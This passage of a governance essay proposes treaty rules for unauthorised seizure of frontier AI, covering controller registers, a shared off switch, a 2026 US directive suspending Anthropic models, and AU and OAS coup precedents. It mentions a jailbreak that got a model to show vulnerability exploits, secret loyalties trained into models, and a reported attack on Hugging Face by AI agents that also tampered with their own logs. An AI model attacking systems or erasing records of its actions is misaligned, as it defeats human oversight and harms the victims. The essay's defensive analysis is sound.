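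Under a host-law test, nothing would count as unauthorised before the last step, and the same might be true under a constitutional test. By then other states could probably do very little. The paper warns that a successful coup in the leading AI country could let its leaders dominate the rest of the world. Under an ownership test, the government's takeover of the laboratories would count as unauthorised only if their owners objected, and they might welcome the compensation. With a register, the government would have to notify other members when command passed to the new project and again when it passed to the small group. Neither notice would prove bad intent, but members could ask questions while there was still time to act on the answers.

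The paper also proposes rules for the legitimate use of AI. Systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. No individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should develop such systems with AI from several independent providers. Neither private companies nor small groups of officials should develop AI-enabled weapons without government oversight. Government AI should not serve partisan interests.

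These rules are meant mainly for company policies and government contracts, and only some would work in a treaty. Inspectors could check how many people must approve an order or how many suppliers an army uses, but they would struggle to agree on whether a tax ministry's AI served partisan interests. The paper concedes that it is unclear how an AI system should interpret the law when the parties to a dispute make contradictory claims. It also concedes that some acts that enable a coup, such as inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, may be legal, which counts against any test that relies on domestic law alone.

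### Barriers to expropriation

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) takes the ownership test about as far as it can go. He suggests that companies should develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of what people can do) and that investors worldwide, including those in rival states, should be able to buy their shares. The host government would still regulate the companies, and could block unsafe products, vet staff and stop development until a company met safety standards. But it would give up the option to nationalise them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

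Bostrom expects governments to be tempted to break such promises, so he lists ways to make that harder. Companies could hold some of their intellectual property through overseas firms, as oil and mining companies do in unstable countries. They could also place data centres and copies of the weights in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would have their own reasons to resist expropriation.

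His most unusual suggestion is a shared off switch. Each of a group of countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to data centres in the United States, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for example, the data centres would shut down once six countries stopped sending messages, leaving only three.

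This is close to a trigger with an automatic response, but nobody has defined the event that would set it off. Bostrom writes that the countries could disable hardware "if certain conditions are met". In an appendix, he has them halt the data centres until they are satisfied that their "contractual rights are respected". This condition protects shareholders, so it would cover a government that confiscated foreigners' shares. It would not obviously cover a president who left the shares alone, paid dividends on time and took personal command of the model. The keyholders would have to decide for themselves what counted, and six governments with a trade grievance could disable the hardware in the same way.

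Spreading the assets also creates risks. Each additional site with a copy of the weights is another place they could be stolen from, and puts them within reach of another government's soldiers. Bostrom accepts that foreign governments might, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their territory if the United States broke its commitments. Under the draft definition, that would also be a seizure unless the agreement had authorised it.

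He prefers property law to treaties partly because the United States has broken international commitments before. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate on atomic energy during and after the war, but Congress ended the cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946. In American courts, a later statute overrides even a treaty the Senate has approved. The Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

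This argument is good on compensation but weaker on control, because the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property for public use if it pays. A court could award the shareholders of a nationalised laboratory hundreds of billions of dollars and leave the model with the government. A treaty could still serve as a trigger despite the later-statute rule. The rule stops other states from enforcing the treaty in American courts, but the United States would still be in breach under international law, and the other members could still act together.

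### Orders that restrict and orders that take command

A definition of unauthorised seizure that covered actions by the host state could easily include ordinary regulation. The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best available case for working out how to distinguish regulation from seizure.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied under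 protest and called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models could do the same, though this is the company's account of its own product. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and promised the government early access to future models. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the interval as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

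Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. Commerce can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often used such letters for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

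Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners of every nationality. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. A user in the United States sees the model's answers but not its weights, and Commerce had earlier taken the position that only potential access to a technology does not release it. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

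A trigger based on the host state's law would have left other states waiting for a judgment on American export regulations while the models were off. They could not have relied on a careful internal review either. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

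It is better to classify the order by its effect on who commanded the model. Commerce restricted who could use Fable, but it did not obtain the weights or start giving the model instructions. Anthropic could still change the model, stop it or leave it off. On those facts the order was not a seizure, even if a court were to find it unlawful. Foreign customers had a real complaint, but it was about losing a service and belongs in trade talks or an American court.

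The order does show how a restriction could turn into control. It cut off some of Anthropic's own staff from the model because of their nationality. A government that could choose which engineers worked on a model would be partway to choosing who directed it. If the government had also told Anthropic to train Fable to favour the president's party, or had kept the model running only for its own officials, it would have effectively taken control of the model, even though the company still owned the weights.

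Two other episodes from 2026 were further from seizure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which left OpenAI in command of it. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Just Security mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out, but the designation did not give the department control of a model. The Defense Production Act is a stronger tool, since it lets the president force companies to accept and prioritise government orders. An order under that act to supply a model without its safeguards would be much harder to classify, because the state would be directing what the system did.

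Congress has considered a more formal process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their models down. It covers systems that would take more than $100 million of computing power to train, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the House's official record. In August he was still pressing for a vote (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

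Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, a model hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The secretary would have to consult two other senior officials and report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

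The bill's process is much closer to what other states could accept as lawful direction, because the grounds are public and a court can review them. The June jailbreak would probably not have qualified, because a user got round the safeguards, whereas the bill mostly covers what a model does against its developer's wishes. But the bill would not repeal the export powers that Commerce used, so the government could still send another private letter.

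The bill also does not specify whose permission prevails when a model's developer and operator disagree. It repeatedly refers to what the "developer or operator" intended or authorised, as if the two would always agree. But an army running a model built by a private company might remove a safety restriction that the company insists on. The army, as operator, would have authorised the change, but the company, as developer, would not. An international agreement would need to settle this for every covered system. The bill does not list the theft of weights by people either.

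### The African Union's experience

The African Union (AU) has tried to write a rule about legitimate control of a government. Its Constitutive Act commits members to reject "unconstitutional changes of governments", and Article 30 bars governments that take power that way from taking part in AU activities. The Inter-American Democratic Charter is a similar attempt in the Americas.

The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which the AU adopted in 2007, lists five kinds of unconstitutional change:

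- a coup against an elected government
- an intervention by mercenaries to replace one
- its replacement by armed rebels
- a government's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election
- a change to the constitution or the law that infringes the principles of democratic change of government

The last two items matter most for AI, because they cover incumbents, who have no need to storm the palace.

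Saeed and Weldemariam argue in *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* that the rules have not worked well. They find no stable standard for what counts as restoring constitutional order, and they think the rules assume a constitutional order that is often missing. Their cases support this in different ways.

In Mali, soldiers overthrew President Keïta in August 2020. The AU suspended the country, then lifted the suspension that October, after a civilian-led transitional government had taken office under military supervision. When it did so, the coup's leader, Assimi Goïta, was vice-president and still had enough power to seize control again. In May 2021 he arrested the interim president and prime minister, saying that they had violated the transitional charter.

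Sudan's army dissolved the transitional government in October 2021, and the AU suspended the country, clearly applying its rule. When the crisis became a war, the suspension made it harder for the AU to deal with the people whose agreement any settlement would need, so it worked with them indirectly while refusing to recognise them.

Guinea is the most awkward case. The AU did not suspend the country when President Alpha Condé held a referendum in 2020 that reset his term limits, but it did when Mamady Doumbouya overthrew him in 2021. Article 25(4) of the Charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore constitutional order. Doumbouya stood anyway, won in December 2025 and took office in January 2026. Five days later the AU congratulated him and lifted the suspension.

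In Madagascar, an elite army unit sided with protesters in October 2025, and President Rajoelina fled. The High Constitutional Court declared the presidency vacant and transferred power to a colonel. The African Union called this unconstitutional and suspended Madagascar, but southern Africa's regional bloc declined to suspend it. Members of an AI agreement could split similarly if a domestic court approved a general's takeover of an AI laboratory.

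Saeed and Weldemariam compare Guinea with Guinea-Bissau, which the AU suspended immediately after a coup in November 2025, and see a structural inconsistency in the AU's response. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the AU had suspended Guinea promptly too. It was fairly consistent in declaring that soldiers had taken power, but much less consistent in dealing with incumbents who bent the rules and in deciding when a suspension should end. An AI trigger needs the prompt declaration most, since members must act before a copy of the system spreads or a new commander consolidates control. But the Guinean case shows that a drafter also has to specify who gets control back. Otherwise, whoever took the system can wait until the other members recognise their control.

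### A register with limits on each entry

The following wording uses the register as the main test and builds a constitutional safeguard into each entry.

> The "legitimate controller" of a covered system is the person or body that the host state has entered in the register as entitled to direct it, when acting by the procedure in that entry. Each entry must name at least two offices, neither of which takes orders from the other. Both must consent before anyone else takes command of the system or alters it to obey a particular person. A change to an entry takes effect ninety days after the host state notifies the members. An order under the host state's law to stop, limit or inspect a system is not a seizure, unless it reserves the system for those who gave the order. Nobody who takes part in a seizure may become the legitimate controller of that system.

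For an American laboratory, the entry might name the company, acting through its board, as the controller. It might let the government take control if the president asks and a federal court agrees, much as investigators need a judge's warrant to search a house. The court could meet in secret when security requires it. An entry could also name a joint body, such as the international AI project that William MacAskill has proposed.

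Requiring consent from two offices covers the founder as well as the president. A chief executive who secretly retrained a model to obey him personally, without consent from outside his own chain of command, would have seized the system even if company law allowed it. The rule fails if both offices conspire.

The ninety-day delay is a guess at a reasonable period. Without a delay, a general could seize a data centre and register himself the next day. But a real emergency might require the government to take command within hours, for example if a model had begun attacking hospitals and its developer could not stop it. The host state could include an emergency procedure in the original register entry, and it could always order a shutdown without changing the register.

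The exception for regulation covers orders like the one in June and shutdowns under the Kill Switch bill, but not orders that would give a few officials the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. The last sentence is stricter than the AU's practice in Guinea. It might be too strict if only the people who had taken a system could run it safely, but members could still negotiate with them without recognising their control as legitimate.

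When a developer is in one country and its data centre in another, the agreement should treat the developer's country as the host state for the entry. The other country could still regulate the building and cut off its power, but its soldiers would have no right to direct the model.

### The sovereignty objection

Many governments would reject even this limited rule. Who governs and who may own a company are among the most basic matters a state decides for itself. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that states may not use coercion to interfere in each other's choice of political or economic system. International law has also long allowed governments to nationalise businesses if they compensate the owners. A clause that treated a government's control of its own country's AI as possible theft would seem to contradict both principles.

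The democratic version of the objection is probably stronger. Voters can elect and remove a president, but not the board of an AI company. If an elected government decides that a private laboratory has become too dangerous or too powerful, foreign states have no obvious right to take the laboratory's side. Some of those states may be dictatorships, and a rival could allege a seizure just when the government was trying to control a reckless company. The burden would also be very uneven. The United States hosts many of the leading laboratories, so an American president might reasonably see the clause as aimed at him.

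Consent answers much of the legal argument. A state that joins the agreement accepts the rule, as AU members accepted Article 30, and the host state writes its own entry. Other members would compare the host state's conduct with its promises, without having to decide whether its president was legitimate. The democratic argument is harder to answer, but the draft leaves an elected government free to regulate, restrict or shut down any laboratory. It limits only the power to take command of a system without a second office's consent, and most democracies already limit searches and surveillance in a similar way.

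The main reply is that the effects cross borders. People abroad have no vote in the host state, though they may suffer most from a seizure there. Bostrom points out that a nationalised American project would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership and influence. Users abroad lost a service because of the June directive, but nobody attacked them, so the case for a collective response rests mostly on harms that have not yet happened. That case supports giving other states a say over the system, but not over who should be president.

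Leaders might still accept the clause for selfish reasons. Forethought argues that people who do not know who will be able to seize power all have an interest in preventing it. This argument is weaker for a sitting president, who knows he is well placed to do so, but legislators and opposition parties lack that advantage. The president would also gain some assurance about his rivals. China's entry would presumably name bodies under the Communist Party, and it would be hard to find two that do not take orders from the same leadership. Washington might still accept a weaker entry, because even a weak one would give it grounds to act if a single general took command of a Chinese system.

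The objection succeeds in one respect, because a president whose party controlled Congress could get a statute passed, file a new entry naming two friendly offices and wait ninety days. Other member states could protest during that time, but no seizure would have taken place.

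## Judging when control is seriously impaired

The draft definition of seizure covers both a foreign intelligence service that copies the world's most capable model and an employee who takes home the weights of a weak one. If both events obliged a dozen governments to act, they would soon stop taking the obligation seriously. The agreement therefore needs a severity threshold, and the closest existing wording comes from a text about coups.

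### "Seriously impairs" in the Americas

The Organization of American States (OAS) adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter in Lima on 11 September 2001. Article 20 applies when an unconstitutional "alteration" of a member's constitutional regime "seriously impairs the democratic order". Any member, or the Secretary General, may then call the Permanent Council, where the members' ambassadors sit, to make a "collective assessment" and begin diplomacy. If diplomacy fails, or the matter is urgent, the Council must call a special session of the General Assembly. Under Article 21, the Assembly suspends the state by a two-thirds vote if it finds an "unconstitutional interruption" of the democratic order and diplomacy has failed. Under Article 19, either event bars the government from taking part in OAS meetings "while it persists".

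The Charter lists the essential elements of democracy, such as free elections and the separation of powers, but does not define "seriously", "alteration" or "interruption". The vagueness helped get it adopted. Nikken, a former president of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, describes the negotiations in *Collective Defense of Democracy* (Ayala Corao and Nikken Bellshaw-Hógg, 2006). A first proposal failed to win consensus in June 2001. Brazil wanted precise, gradual steps, but it also feared that the Charter would let some states impose their political culture on others. Nikken regards the wording the negotiators settled on as the language of diplomats, not lawyers.

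The members first used the power of suspension against Honduras. On 28 June 2009 soldiers detained President Manuel Zelaya and flew him out of the country. The OAS's *Resolution on the Political Crisis in Honduras* (2009), dated 1 July, demanded his return and allowed 72 hours for diplomacy. On 4 July the Assembly suspended Honduras by 33 votes to none. The OAS's *Suspension of the Right of Honduras to Participate* (2009) calls the coup an "alteration" in its preamble and an "interruption" further down, although only an interruption justifies suspension. The members did not discuss whether the impairment was serious, and with the president in exile they did not need to.

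Venezuela was harder to judge because its government dismantled the opposition's powers step by step. In May 2016 the Secretary General, Luis Almagro, submitted a report asking for a collective assessment. The Council met on 23 June and took no decision. In March 2017 Venezuela's Supreme Court took over the powers of the opposition-controlled National Assembly, then partly reversed itself. Bolivia, which was chairing the Council, cancelled the session on the ruling. Honduras's ambassador took the chair instead, and the delegates of Bolivia and Venezuela called the meeting "illegal" and a "coup" (PanAm Post, 2017).

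That meeting adopted a resolution without a formal vote. Juez reports in *OAS Declares "a Violation of the Constitutional Order" in Venezuela* that four of the 23 delegations present abstained and two objected. She quotes the resolution as describing a "serious" alteration, but the version published by Canada's government, the OAS's *Resolution on the recent events in Venezuela* (2017), expresses "grave" concern and does not call the alteration itself serious. The Council had found an alteration without finding that it seriously impaired anything.

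In June 2018 the OAS Assembly's *Resolution on the Situation in Venezuela* (2018) repeated the finding, declared that Venezuela's presidential election lacked legitimacy, and called for the use of Articles 20 and 21. It passed by 19 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to CGTN's *OAS passes resolution to vote on suspension of Venezuela's membership* (2018). Suspending Venezuela required 23 of the 34 votes, and no suspension followed. The OAS had used the same word, "alteration", for Honduras, which it suspended within six days, and for Venezuela, which it had not suspended after two years of argument.

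Politics was responsible for much of this, along with the missing definition. A court that takes over a parliament has plainly breached the separation of powers, and the delegates who abstained could see that. In Americas Quarterly's *Why a Shield for Democracy in the Americas is Under Strain*, the political scientist Thomas Legler criticises the lack of a clear definition, but also observes that governments of the left and right both try to shield their own side, and that members have acted against small and medium-sized states more than against regional powers. A better definition would not have changed Bolivia's vote, but it might have moved some of the abstainers, because a government that wanted to avoid acting would have had to deny a fact instead of questioning whether a vague term applied.

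Nicaragua's case shows that even a finding that democracy has been lost entirely may lead to very little action. President Daniel Ortega announced in 2026 that the country would hold no more elections. At the Organization of American States, a proposal to convene the region's foreign ministers failed to get the necessary 18 votes on 5 August, then passed with 29 two weeks later (Diario Libre, *La OEA aprueba reunión de cancilleres para abordar la crisis política*, 2026). The resolution stated that representative democracy "no longer exists in Nicaragua" (De Andres, *Organization of American States approves meeting of foreign ministers on Nicaragua crisis*, 2026). On 2 October the ministers created a voluntary group to seek dialogue and gave it 60 days to report. They could not suspend Nicaragua because it had left the organisation in 2023. Brazil and Uruguay still recorded objections to a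 sentence about possible danger to regional peace and security (Caracol Radio, *OEA crea grupo para buscar diálogo con Nicaragua ante crisis democrática*, 2026).

In a speech in January 2005, former US president Jimmy Carter called the Charter "weak because it is vague" about what would violate it, according to the Carter Center. The volume by Ayala Corao and Nikken Bellshaw-Hógg lists nine conditions he proposed, including failing to hold periodic elections, ending an elected official's term unconstitutionally and declaring an unjustified state of emergency. The Carter Center's contributors to the volume argued that such violations would amount to serious impairment and that the OAS should then act without delay.

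The list is an improvement because it includes factual questions, such as whether a government has held an election. But words such as "unjustified" and "systematic" bring back some of the vagueness. An agreement on AI can be more precise because control over a machine depends largely on physical and technical facts, such as whether a switch works, which engineers can check without agreeing on a theory of democracy.

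### Five questions about control

A developer can lose one kind of control over a system and keep the rest. Five questions cover the main kinds:

- Can the legitimate controller still locate every copy of the system?
- Can it keep others from using or altering the system?
- Can it direct what the system does?
- Can it stop the system?
- Can it restore the position it was in before the seizure?

No treaty, regulator or standards body has adopted this list. It is a proposal, and a drafter might reasonably divide the subject differently.

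Members should ask the questions separately about each copy. After a theft, the developer's copy usually works as before, so a government that checked only that copy would find nothing wrong. The table compares the developer's copy with the stolen one, and with a system that stays in place while soldiers occupy the data centre.

| Can the legitimate controller... | Developer's own copy after a theft | Stolen copy | System under military occupation |
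|---|---|---|---|
| locate it? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| exclude others? | Yes, after closing the breach | No | No |
| direct it? | Yes | No | No |
| stop it? | Yes | No | No, unless someone outside can cut the power |
| restore the earlier position? | It never lost command of this copy | Only by accounting for every duplicate | Yes, if the soldiers leave and an unaltered version survives |

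Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a developer with one stolen copy and ten safe ones would score well even though the safe copies do not reduce the danger from the stolen one.

Some of the questions also matter more than others. Laboratories may lose track of an old backup through bad record-keeping, so a failure to locate every copy calls for a search rather than an international response. If an intruder can use a system but not change it, the developer has failed to keep the intruder out, but can often fix this by changing the passwords.

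The hardest thing to establish is whether the controller can direct the system. If a model has a secret loyalty, its developer will believe they control it until the person it is loyal to gives it an instruction. Members must therefore base their judgement on how the system behaves, and should be able to revise it when new evidence appears.

The developer's ability to stop the system should carry the most weight. A developer that can switch off a misused copy can end the danger without help from another state. Otherwise someone else has to act, usually a foreign government if the copy is running abroad. States would want an international trigger for this situation.

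The last question, about restoring the earlier position, is better for deciding when a response should end. Under the Inter-American Charter, a government is excluded for as long as the impairment lasts, but the members have some freedom in judging when the impairment is over. In 2009 they demanded Zelaya's return to the presidency, but they readmitted Honduras in June 2011, after he had come home, with an elected successor in office. For stolen weights, a response would never end if it had to last until someone proved that no duplicate existed. The practical standard has to be lower, such as having no good evidence that another copy is in use.

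Members also need to know how long a loss of control must last before it counts. An administrator who is locked out for an hour has briefly lost the ability to stop the system, but a treaty need not cover such short lapses. A limit of 72 hours seems reasonable, though it is only a guess. It would give a developer time to regain control of its own machines with help from the police. If a copy is already running in a hostile state's data centre, waiting three days would achieve nothing, so members should be free to act as soon as the developer clearly has no realistic prospect of stopping it.

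### Computation and tested capability

Losing control of a weak model does not justify action by several governments, so the threshold also has to reflect what the system can do. Legislators have mostly used training compute as a proxy for capability. California sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations belongs to its most capable class.

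An inspector can estimate the computation used to train a model before anyone has tested it, by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second would reach California's threshold in about 29 days. The calculation requires no judgement about what is dangerous, which makes it attractive for a treaty between governments that distrust each other.

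A fixed computation threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that such improvements had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations by using about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later, an eighth as much. After four years it would need a sixty-fourth. A model as dangerous as those the legislators meant to cover could then fall well below the threshold.

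Computation is also getting cheaper, so more ordinary models exceed the threshold. The threshold can therefore both miss dangerous models and include harmless ones. Regular updates would reduce one problem but worsen the other, since raising the threshold would exclude more harmless models but also miss more dangerous ones, and lowering it would have the opposite effect.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it use more computing power on each answer, a practice known as inference scaling. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for a system that could halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Much of that system would depend on monitoring chips, but the paper lists the viability of governing AI through computation, and the implications of inference scaling, among its open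 research questions.

The alternative is to test what a model can do. Several companies already do this and sort their models into levels. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September, in the post *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

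In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

Other governments could learn far more about a theft from these levels than from a count of operations. A copy of a model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous to any country with a power grid, even if its developer used few operations to train it. But the companies write the definitions of the levels, run most of the tests and can revise both. OpenAI's "Critical" level concerns cyberattacks, while the threshold that Anthropic considered concerns weapons, so a treaty that referred to each developer's highest level would cover different dangers depending on whose model the thief took. A company might also hesitate to declare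 a high level if that brought in international inspectors.

An agreement would therefore need its own short list of dangerous abilities and its own tests, though it could take much of the wording from the companies. The tests should use the model without its safeguards, because a thief with the weights can usually remove the safeguards. Members would also have to revise the tests often. OpenAI went from its first "High" designation to its first "Critical" one in about seven months, and many treaty bodies meet less often than that.

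Computation could still determine which systems the agreement covers, so that developers know early that they must register and test them. Tested ability would determine how grave a loss is. If a thief takes a model during training, before anyone has tested it, the members could presume that it has every ability on the list until a test shows otherwise. This is harsh on a developer whose model turns out to be harmless, but the developer could settle the matter by testing the copy it still has.

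### The effect of open models

Some stolen models soon stop giving the thief much of an advantage, because other developers publish models that are about as good. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. If the lag is L months and a model is stolen t months after release, the thief's exclusive advantage lasts about L − t months. With a four-month lag, a theft three months after release gives the thief roughly one month before anyone can download something similar, and a theft after five months gives no exclusive advantage.

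Even the one month would shrink in practice. A thief needs time to set up the model, though probably not much if he already has a data centre. The members lose more time, because the developer has to notice the theft and they have to agree on a response. In 2001, NATO took about three weeks to confirm that Article 5 applied, even though the attack had been televised. At that pace, members would have a week left to act on a theft three months after release, even if the developer had noticed it at once.

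This reasoning fails for models that a developer has not released. The four-month figure measures how far open models are behind closed models that outsiders can use and measure. If a laboratory keeps a finished model for its own research, t has no starting point. If a thief takes such a model two months before its planned release, and open models would catch up four months after the release, he has about six months. If the laboratory has decided never to release the model because it is too dangerous, nobody can say how long he has. Models that go only to selected partners, as Mythos 5 did, raise a similar difficulty.

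An average lag is also a poor guide to particular abilities. Open models might match a closed one at writing and mathematics within four months but remain much worse at finding software flaws, perhaps because their developers left out the relevant training. They might also be ahead in some other ability. It is better to run the agreement's tests on the best open models and see whether any passes. Members can use the four-month lag to decide roughly when to test, but they should not use it as a substitute for testing.

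If an intruder takes command of a system on which banks and hospitals rely, the danger comes from the intruder's position inside that system, and it is no smaller because an equally good model can be downloaded. The availability of open models should therefore reduce the gravity assigned to copying weights, but not to taking command of a system.

One objection to counting open models is that each dangerous model companies publish would make a theft matter less, yet a criminal gang with a stolen copy is no less dangerous because a second gang can download one. That is true, but responding to the theft would not help much either. Members could spend weeks tracking down the stolen copy while anyone with enough computing power downloaded its equivalent, a danger that only a rule on publication would address.

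### Wording the threshold

The following wording combines control, ability and time.

A seizure causes "serious impairment" if it leaves a working copy of a covered system that has a listed dangerous ability, and the legitimate controller cannot stop that copy and has no realistic prospect of doing so within 72 hours of discovering the seizure. The members test for the listed abilities with the system's safeguards removed, and presume that a system has every listed ability until a test shows otherwise. Copying alone does not cause serious impairment if anyone can lawfully download a model that shows the same listed abilities in testing. A seizure also causes serious impairment if the system kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars of damage, while out of the controller's command. The impairment ends when the controller again commands its own copies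 and the members have no good evidence that anyone is using another copy. If the seizure consisted only of copying, the impairment also ends when a model that shows the same listed abilities in testing becomes lawfully available to everyone.

The figures in the sentence about deaths and damage come from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The sentence covers an intruder who does enormous damage and leaves before the 72 hours are over. Here, unlike in California's law, harm is only an additional way to reach the threshold.

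The word *lawfully* prevents a thief from making his act count as less serious by publishing the stolen weights online. But if he does publish them, the impairment continues in law until somebody releases an equivalent with permission, even though millions of people may already have the model. Members would then have few useful measures left except restricting large-scale use, so the continuing legal finding might achieve little.

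The first list of abilities could be limited to breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help and giving substantial help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A longer list would cover more dangers but would give governments more to argue about. Some would want to add the ability to carry out AI research, because a thief could use it to improve the stolen model. There is a good case for adding it, although it would be harder to design a test for than breaking into a computer.

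### A theft and a takeover

Suppose a developer publicly releases a model that can break into well-defended systems when its safeguards are removed. Three months later, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights to a data centre in its own country. The developer notices after two weeks.

The developer cannot locate, direct or stop the stolen copy. Its customers notice nothing, because it still controls its own copy and has closed the breach. No court or police force outside the foreign state can stop the stolen copy either, so waiting 72 hours would not change the answer. The system is on the register, and the developer's tests, which the members repeat, show that it has a listed ability.

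Only the effect of open models is in doubt. By the four-month average, the service had about a month's advantage when it took the weights, and half of that has gone. A government that wanted to stay out could argue that the theft will be irrelevant before the members finish their first meeting. The members therefore test the best open models, which come close to the stolen model on general tasks but cannot break into well-defended systems, so the impairment is serious. If one of the open models had been able to, the theft would have fallen below the threshold.

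Now suppose that, instead of the service copying the weights, an intruder obtains an administrator's password for the same model, rewrites its instructions for every user and locks out the developer's engineers. The engineers know where the system is, but they cannot use their own accounts to exclude the intruder, direct the model or stop it.

After six hours, staff at the data centre cut the power. Engineers replace the passwords, restore a copy of the model saved before the intrusion and have it running again the next day. Network records show no outgoing transfer large enough to contain even a compressed copy of the weights. Nobody has died, and the damage is limited to some lost business and embarrassment.

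This was a seizure, because the intruder took command of a covered system without authority. The model has the same dangerous ability as in the theft, and the results for open models are irrelevant because the intruder took command of a running system. The impairment is still not serious, because the developer was able to stop the only copy within 72 hours. Other members would receive a warning and might help find the intruder, but they would have no duty to do more.

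That result depends heavily on the network records. If the intruder had erased them, the developer would not know whether a second copy had left the building. The members would then have to decide how much evidence they needed to treat the takeover as a theft.

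## Proving what happened in time to act

An intruder who takes control of a system may also be able to erase the records of what he did there. AI agents have tried something similar. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents also worked hard to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Members of an agreement therefore cannot assume that a developer's records are complete, and they need rules on what other evidence counts and how much is enough.

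Governments may have to prove four things: that someone took a system's weights or gained control of it, which system was involved, who did it, and whether a state was responsible. They need only the first two to warn one another and start looking for a stolen copy. To take measures against another government, they must also show that a state was responsible, which usually takes longest. If a trigger required proof of all four before anyone could act, even a warning would have to wait until the intelligence agencies had finished.

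### Whether weights left or command changed

Access logs record which account opened which files, and network records show how much data left the building and where it went. If an administrator's account opens the model weights at night and a terabyte then goes to an unfamiliar address, somebody has probably copied them. Either record alone is much weaker evidence, because engineers open the weights for ordinary reasons and a routine backup can send out terabytes. Encryption hides what a transfer contains, and an insider who walks out with a drive leaves no network record.

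Developers can make logs harder to falsify by sending each entry immediately to a separate machine that the system's administrators cannot alter. They can also deposit a hash of the log with an outside body every hour. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. The log will therefore no longer match the deposited hash if an intruder later edits it, or if a developer or government adds entries afterwards to invent a theft. The method does not help if the intruder already controls the machine that writes the entries.

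A change of command is easier to test. The legitimate controller can send the system an instruction and see whether it obeys. The controller can also compare the hash of the weights in use with the one deposited when it registered the system, which would expose later tampering. Neither check would reveal a secret loyalty trained into the model before registration.

### Which system was taken

Victims of an attack by an AI system may be unable to tell which model carried it out. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face at first did not know which language model had powered the agents, or even whether it was open-weight or hosted by a company.

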